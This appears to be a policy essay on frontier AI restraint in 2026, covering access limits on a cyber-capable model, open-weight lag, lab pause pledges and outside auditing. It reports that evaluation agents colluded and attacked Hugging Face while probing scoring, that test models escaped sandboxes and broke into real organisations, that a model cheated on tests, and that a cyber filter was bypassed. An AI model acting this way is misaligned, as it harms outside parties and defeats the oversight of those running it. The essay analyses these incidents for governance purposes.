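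The strongest suppliers of open models were becoming more cautious just as their government threatened to require caution. This is some evidence that a credible threat of law makes companies more cautious, although Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in April, apparently for business reasons. Safety may not be the government's main motive either. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets.

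### Unauthorised users on the first day

The case for limiting access depends partly on whether the limits keep people out. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online group had used information from a data breach at another company to get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic chose about 50 organisations carefully, but each had employees, contractors and suppliers whose mistakes could let an outsider in. Every new partner brings more such people, so giving more defenders access makes a leak more likely even when all the new partners are trustworthy.

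The intruders used a model that Anthropic still hosted, however, so the company could end their access once it knew about them. If they had copied the weights, the restriction would have ended permanently. The incident shows that partner-only access can leak, and that the damage from a leak can be limited while the weights stay secret.

### How much time the limit bought

Anthropic intended the restriction to give defenders a head start. It lasted 63 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June, or some weeks longer for partners who had the model before the announcement.

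Fable 5 only partly ended the head start, because its filters still blocked most high-risk cyber work. But TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers got around one of the filters within days and in one case obtained attack code. Anthropic disputed the severity of the bypass, showing that less capable rival models could do the same.

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters, so the publication of equally capable open weights is a more natural end point. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that usually takes. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months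 on the short tasks and did worse on the long one. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

If that lag is counted from 7 April, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between 7 August and 7 November. AISI cautions against this kind of projection because its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had ever measured.

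The first open model to appear after this estimate, Kimi K3, fell well short of the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached an average of step 17 in the same simulated attack, against 28.5 for theirs, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a test based on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Moonshot published the weights anyway (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

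GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic ran it on the same browser test and got complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had produced 56. A difference of six in 410 attempts is too small to mean much, so on this test an open model had caught up about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

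Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and it has an interest in making open models look dangerous. Independent results are more mixed. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). In separate tests of finding flaws planted in open-source code, about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined drew on code the model had memorised, so its score may overstate its skill with unfamiliar software. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of several cyber benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI, and places GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind closed models. If he counts from its August release, GLM-5.3 matches closed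 models from January or February, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had probably caught up at attacking one part of a browser but was still behind in general.

| Possible end of the head start | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Why it may not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Filters blocked most high-risk cyber work |
| Kimi K3's weights | Planned by 27 July | About 111 | Much weaker than the best American models |
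| GLM-5.3's weights | About 28 August | About 143 | Matched Mythos Preview on one test, probably not overall |
| AISI's lag, counted from 7 April | 7 August to 7 November | 122 to 214 | AISI does not treat its estimate as a forecast for this model |

Two to seven months is therefore a fair range, depending on what one thinks Anthropic was withholding. The restriction itself may account for only part of that, since Anthropic would have needed some time to prepare a public release anyway.

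Attackers may also have needed Mythos Preview less than its publicity suggested. In one independent test, all eight open-source models identified one of the headline flaws Mythos Preview had found. One of these models had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens. But the testers already knew the flaw was there, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an enormous amount of code, most of which was presumably sound. A model that flagged all code as flawed would also have passed, so the result means little without knowing how often the small models flag sound code. Spotting a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack, which Kimi K3 failed to do three months later.

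A capable model does not immediately make someone a capable attacker. In June a security researcher told Axios that many of the AI-made attack tools in circulation weren't very good, because criminals had more ambition than skill (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Defenders may therefore have more time than the benchmarks suggest.

In December, AISI reported that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open models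 still trail by four to seven months, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Each new generation of closed models therefore begins another interval of this kind, and defenders have to use it to prepare before the next one begins.

### What defenders did with the time

Two weeks after the April announcement, Mozilla said it had found and fixed 271 security flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview.

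Few others seem to have been as quick as Mozilla. Anthropic said in May that its first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, only 10 per cent of the flaws had been disclosed and less than 1 per cent had a fix. That last figure is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's 271 fixes, which alone would be 2.7 per cent of 10,000. Either the total had grown to more than 27,000 since May or Garrity was counting a different set of flaws.

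The raw count probably exaggerates the work left to do. Garrity found that Mythos rated about 90 per cent of its discoveries as high severity, while the software's maintainers rated nearer 60 per cent that way. A few repairs to a browser that millions of people use may also matter more than hundreds in obscure programs. Even if the true share of repaired flaws were ten times Garrity's figure, though, most of the flaws would still have been unrepaired when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

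The security magazine Dark Reading described the human work of fixing flaws as the bottleneck. Somebody has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. A large company can assign engineers to the job, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library in the evenings may receive forty reports in a week and have time for two.

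This weakens the case for restriction, because a head start doesn't protect people whose software stays unrepaired. It also weakens the claim that wide access would have made everyone safer. More people with the model would have found more flaws, but their reports would have gone to the same overworked maintainers. Wide access helps most when the person who finds a flaw can also repair it, such as when a company scans its own code. Anthropic moved toward this kind of use in August with the service that scans customers' code and suggests repairs. Its free scanner for open-source projects, which started in October, is less clearly helpful, because nobody at Anthropic reviews the reports before the maintainers get them.

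Disclosing flaws also informs attackers, who read the announcements too. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into an attack in eight hours, which cost about $20 and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. When attacks are this cheap to develop, users who put off an update for a month take a bigger risk than they used to.

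### Attacks by models still under test

Limits on release determine which outsiders can use a model, so they did nothing to prevent some of the most serious incidents of 2026, in which the companies were running the models themselves.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack didn't involve misuse by a customer, so stricter customer vetting would not have prevented it.

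On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's own tests were therefore putting outside organisations at risk in the same months that it was winning praise for restricting access to a dangerous model.

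An authority that could only approve or refuse releases would not have helped in either case, because nobody was asking to release anything at the time. These incidents count against relying on release licences as much as on voluntary limits. They support rules on how developers isolate and monitor models during training and testing, which the White House accord mentions in general terms.

Such accidents also happen outside companies. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. A law that requires more testing before release would create more opportunities for such accidents, unless it also sets standards for the places where models are tested.

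## Whether companies keep restrictions that cost them business

A company that restricts a model gives up sales, and a rival with a similar model can win those sales. The second of the five functions of regulation is to keep a rule in place when it becomes costly.

### An invented example with two companies

Suppose two companies each finish an equally dangerous model. Each must choose whether to restrict its model to selected customers or release it to everyone, without knowing what the other will do. If both restrict, each earns 4. If only one releases, it earns 10 minus the 3 it expects to lose through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the other earns 1. If both release, they share the market and each earns 6 minus the same 3.

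| If the rival... | Holding back earns | Releasing earns, at a cost of 3 | Releasing earns, at a cost of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| releases | 1 | 3 | −1 |

At a cost of 3, a company earns more by releasing whatever its rival does. It earns 7 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 3 rather than 1 if the rival releases. Both companies therefore release and earn 3 each, although both would have earned 4 by holding back. Promising each other to hold back doesn't solve this, because a company that expects its rival to keep the promise earns 3 more by breaking it.

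Suppose a law adds 4 to the cost of releasing, through fines or liability, bringing the total to 7. Both companies now hold back, because that is the better choice in both rows. This result depends on the expected penalty. A fine of 40 that a regulator imposes one time in ten adds 4, but if companies expect to pay it one time in a hundred, it adds only 0.4 and they still release.

A law that falls a little short of making both companies hold back may still stop one of them, leaving the other to take most of the market. If the total cost of releasing is 5.5, a company earns more by releasing when its rival holds back (4.5 rather than 4), but more by holding back when its rival releases (1 rather than 0.5).

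Restraint can also last without a law if it pays well enough. Suppose selected customers pay so much that each company earns 8 when both hold back, and the cost of releasing is again 3. A company that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, since releasing would earn it only 7. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, since that earns it 3 rather than 1. Mutual restraint and mutual release are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on whether the companies trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, a company does better on average by holding back only if the chance that its rival will do so is more than two in three.

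The example leaves out harm to the public. The cost of 3 is only what the company itself expects to lose, and the harm to everyone else could be 50 without changing either company's choice. The example also has the companies choose only once. Real companies compete repeatedly, and one may hold back today for fear that its rival will retaliate next year. That fear is weaker if an early lead is hard to reverse, or if neither company can see what the other is doing. Real companies can also hold back part of a model and sell the rest, so restraint costs them much less than in the example.

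### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment.

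The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives for withdrawing the pledge is close to the two-company example. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the pledge before competition had tested it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

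Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had also moved slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to take some of the precautions that Anthropic expected to need later, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers.

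The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy to let it lower its precautions if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily think Anthropic was making a commitment it could not undo, when it had always been able to revise the policy.

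Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to keep a promise it will not follow. The pledge had also given Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since the announcement could have triggered a pause. The new version kept existing protections and added regular risk reports. These are good reasons for Anthropic to have changed its policy, but the change also shows how little outsiders could have relied on the old one. Anthropic withdrew the pledge through its ordinary procedure, in which the chief executive proposed the change and the board voted on it.

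Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures before going ahead. In the example, neither commitment applies when a rival releases.

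Even these promises apply only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The rewrite also removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed only as an ability it was assessing. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of that ability. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

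### Earlier promises and later revisions

Anthropic kept some promises that took real work. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 precautions for a model it was not sure needed them. It has also published its lapses. In the policy's first year, for example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others, though it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

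Other promises changed before they came due. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define the next level of precautions, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. A revision in October 2024 replaced that arrangement, and when a model got ASL-3 protections, Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated. In the month it activated those protections, it also narrowed the security standard they had to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

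Anthropic did not loosen the policy in every revision. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, have outsiders review its risk reports. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months, so whether Anthropic has kept its commitments depends on which version one applies. The missing discussion of Mythos Preview's risks is more serious than a revision because it allegedly breached the policy in force at the time.

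Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, so one company's example can spread without a law. They worry that dropping the pledge could spread the same way. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026), but it was tightening its controls at the time.

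Joint pledges, such as those companies made to the White House in 2023, are harder to use as evidence because they are so loosely worded. A company that keeps one has shown little about what it would do under pressure.

### Training pauses in 2026

At least three times in the second half of 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic stopped or delayed training its most advanced models. Around the time of the February rewrite, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

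In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that the higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

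OpenAI gave no figure for the total cost of the pause. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only about two weeks after announcing the pause.

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

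OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume frontier training, and it told the public on 23 October, three weeks after restarting. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

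Anthropic's delay is the longest of the three. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, from November until at least January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was meant to hold the company to a higher standard and was not a response to any incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic was using the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which includes how well it follows users' intentions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees off the teams that build models, in addition to dozens it had already moved to safety and security work. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by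 January.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so its customers had not yet waited long for a new model.

These pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop means little until somebody has used or tested it, and both companies have now used theirs. They also warn that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. A pause of 11 days risks much less, though it still sets the company back. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which extend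 years ahead. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to keep pauses short.

Rivals did not stop at the same time. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed training in October.

Amodei's November essay gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will propose for its whole industry than adopt alone. He proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed, though this may be a cautious first trial rather than the longest wait it could bear. He also asked for a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to do much the same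 thing.

### Whether holding back was good business

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement of the delay, adding roughly $90 billion to the company's value of around $1.3 trillion. If investors reliably rewarded caution like this, companies would be close to the version of the example in which restraint has a payoff of 8.

One morning's trading is weak evidence of that. Investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and Nolan reports that some experts thought them overblown. The shares had also traded for less than two weeks, after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, so their price was still moving a lot.

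A sceptic could also explain the restriction on Mythos Preview commercially. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Alternatively, Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. A shortage would help explain why it charged partners more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5.

The marketing explanation is probably partly true, since the publicity helped Anthropic whether or not that was the aim. But Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and AISI's tests suggest that the danger was also real.

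The evidence on computing capacity is harder to interpret. A high price could reflect scarce capacity or a model that was expensive to run. If Anthropic restricted access because capacity was scarce, it should have opened access when it had more computers, and if the reason was safety, it should have done so when its filters were ready. In June it released a cheaper model with new filters, which is consistent with both explanations.

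Since June, Anthropic has sold a public model of the same class while blocking high-risk cyber requests. Those filters save little computing compared with withholding the whole model, and they annoy some legitimate customers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost the same per token at launch, so Anthropic did not charge more for the less restricted version. Scarce computing and premium pricing are therefore poor explanations for the remaining cyber limits, though the company may still want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

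A restriction adopted for commercial reasons protects people just as well while those reasons last, but the motive matters for predicting the company's next decision. A company that restricts a model because it lacks computing capacity will lift the restriction once it has built enough, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

### How much of the restraint was costly

None of the companies has published what its restrictions cost, so the costs can only be ranked by what each company gave up. A restriction counts as costly here if the company gave up general sales of a finished frontier model or at least a month of training.

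| Restraint | Length by early December 2026 | What the company gave up | Costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months | Early publication of a research model | No |
| Mythos Preview | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | General sales of its best model | Yes |
| Cyber limits on the Mythos 5 line and GPT-6 Astra | Since June and September | Some security customers | Probably not |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Training time and engineering work | Possibly |
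| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release in October as planned | Sales of a new flagship model | Yes |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Training time | No, because it was brief |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks, unfinished | Training time and staff | Yes |

This count excludes Gemini 4 Argon because Google's reason for restricting it is unclear. The remaining cases are three restrictions that cost a company business, or four if OpenAI's August pause counts, and they all come from two companies.

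Each of the three cases is also a less demanding test than it first appears. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when it believed many rivals would need another six to twelve months to catch up, so it gave up income without losing much of it to competitors. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also seems to have developed a successor fairly quickly, since AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Anthropic's delay is the only one of the three that held up training, but it had barely begun.

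Only the Mythos Preview decision came before the summer's break-ins. When companies made the other decisions, they faced an FTC investigation or senators drafting mandatory rules, and often both. In the two-company example, an expected penalty makes restraint more attractive even before anyone pays it, so the threat of law may explain some of this caution, though there are too few cases to tell how much.

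The long-running cyber limits are the best evidence for voluntary restraint. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had abandoned them by early December, even after a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test. This resembles the stable version of the example, in which each company does well enough by holding back as long as the other holds back too. The limits have lasted because the companies can sell nearly everything else the models do.

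A company's restrictions would face a harder test if a rival sold an equally capable model to everyone without those limits, and the company lost customers for several quarters as a result. None of these cases clearly fits this description. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its delay may come closer, especially if OpenAI or Google has released a better model by then.

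## Whether self-policing works without outside inspection and penalties

A company that keeps a restriction in place may still apply it badly, and outsiders often have only the company's word for how well it works. Other dangerous industries have policed themselves for decades, some with outside inspectors and real penalties and some without. Their records give a rough idea of how much inspection and penalties matter.

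### Five industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry came closest to pure self-policing. After the Bhopal gas leak, its trade association made members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. Companies at first reported on their own progress, and in practice the association did not punish those that did badly. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members across about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. Using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, they found that members' plants improved more slowly than the others.

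In a later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent between 1988 and 2001. But in a companion study they found that membership reduced accidents. One explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. From 2005 the association required members to be certified by outside auditors. The auditors check whether a company has a working management system, not whether its emissions fall, and it is uncertain how much they have improved results.

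After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear reactors set up a much stricter system. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the reports private but tells the industry's chief executives how each plant did, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits INPO with greatly improving safety during the 1980s. The title refers to the companies' main motive, which was fear that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

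Even so, INPO needed the federal regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board how badly the company's managers had failed, and the top executives left.

FINRA, the body Hassabis wants to copy for AI, is also overseen by a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and hears appeals. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join FINRA, which can inspect, fine and expel its members. The results are mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over it, 44 per cent were working in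 the industry again within a year. Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff before his fraud collapsed in 2008.

Biologists provide the most encouraging case of voluntary restraint. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of this work, with stricter containment for experiments they judged riskier. The following year, the National Institutes of Health made similar limits a condition of its grants. Martin Cline lost funding after he broke the rules in a 1980 experiment on patients. Companies that took no federal money were exempt, though many followed the rules anyway. The research caused no known epidemic, but the danger also turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared, so the limits were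 never tested against the hazard they were designed to contain.

The FAA had the power to ground Boeing's aircraft, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. They also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did this delegated work said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash and kept it out of service for 20 months.

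### Where the comparison with AI fails

In these cases, self-policing worked best when outsiders could inspect the work directly and somebody else could shut the plant, withdraw the money or expel the member. Responsible Care originally had neither safeguard. Boeing faced severe penalties, but they did little good while the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which safety issues needed attention. Comparing five famous cases does not separate the effects of inspection and penalties from those of other differences between the industries, though King and Lenox's study did have a comparison group.

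Most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they risked losing few customers when engineers from other plants visited. AI companies, by contrast, worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. They also share less of the damage from one another's failures, since a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic. Still, the summer's incidents led senators to draft rules for the whole industry, so AI companies have some shared incentive to prevent failures, though a weaker one than nuclear operators had.

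It is also easier to tell whether a reactor is well run than to evaluate a frontier model. Inspectors can compare a reactor's emergency shutdowns from year to year. A frontier model may change several times in a year, and a test that was difficult in spring may be useless by autumn. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and watching five companies should be much easier than watching 1,500.

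### What outsiders could check about Mythos Preview

AISI could check the central claim, that the model was unusually good at hacking, by running the model. In its April tests, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. It also completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, although the network had no live defenders. These tests support Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, but they could not show whether the restriction was working. AISI would have needed to examine the partners' security and Anthropic's monitoring to determine that.

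Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was harder to verify, because publishing the flaws before anyone had repaired them would have helped attackers. Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's contractors had checked only 198 reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, but Garrity later found that software maintainers rated far fewer of the flaws as severe. Both groups could be right about the reports they saw, but Anthropic had chosen and paid the contractors.

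Anthropic gave outsiders one way to check its reports on some undisclosed flaws later. It published a cryptographic hash of each report, which is a short code computed from the text without revealing it. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the same text existed in April, but this does not show that the flaw was serious. Outsiders knew about the weaknesses of the Firefox test only because Anthropic had published them.

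Outsiders can also compare a company's actions with its written promises. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published the discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

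*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion probably came too late under the first rule. Anthropic's system card seems to treat the April release to selected organisations as a public deployment. If it does, the paper finds no principled reason to exclude the access given to launch partners weeks earlier, especially since those partners run much of the internet.

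The author is much less sure about the 30-day rule. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, so the earliest possible deadline was 25 March. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic "determines" that the model poses the extra risk, and the policy does not say when it must do so. If Anthropic made that determination on 9 March or later, or never made it, the company complied with the rule. It had described the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than before, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is "significant".

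The main defence came from a commenter outside Anthropic, who thought that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, so the first rule did not apply. Others replied that Anthropic's own wording suggested otherwise. The allegation is plausible but unproven, and no outside body has the authority to settle it. The author doubts that the delay itself did much harm and worries more about a company that cannot follow its own checklist.

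Even if Anthropic had published the discussion on time, readers could not have verified its contents. Three days after releasing it, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists the correction, but outside readers could hardly have discovered the mistake themselves.

### What an auditor would need to see

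A safety case of the kind ARI recommends would make such gaps easier to find. If Anthropic had written one for Project Glasswing, it might have claimed that giving the model to about 50 organisations would not materially help attackers. The evidence would have included checks on each partner and tests of the monitoring. One assumption would have been that only approved people could log in.

That assumption failed on the first day. With a safety case, an auditor would have known which part of the argument to re-examine. She would then have needed the login records, the monitoring alerts and a record of how staff responded to them. She would also have had to try to get in herself, because a company's summary of its defences leaves out any weaknesses the company hasn't noticed.

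METR, a research group, has already reviewed part of a similar argument, the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that its models might automate AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR saw much more than the public did, but much of what it saw was still Anthropic's account of itself.

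Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has begun a more direct test at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. If a model can subvert control without leaving traces in its reasoning, finding no cases in tests or internal use is much less reassuring.

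A few technical methods might let outsiders rely less on what a company tells them. For example, secure hardware can produce a signed statement of which model is running, so that a company could not show an auditor one model and sell another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling deployed AI systems under four governance arrangements. Industry self-regulation did worst, with only one method usable as a main tool (making models' reasoning visible), compared with seven under national regulation. Three verification methods, including signed statements, were "blocked" under self-regulation because someone independent has to vouch for the signatures.

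This result is partly true by definition, because Ansari defines self-regulation as companies policing themselves without an independent certifier. He accepts that an industry group with accredited laboratories or auditors could do better. A law also wouldn't make all three methods available immediately, since two of them still need years of research. But if he is right, companies that want to be believed must let someone else do the checking, which the leading developers promised to do in September.

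### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei said that Anthropic would invite independent evaluators to work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Evaluators inside a company can read its internal records and ask its engineers how it trains and uses its models. Testing a finished model over the internet reveals little about this.

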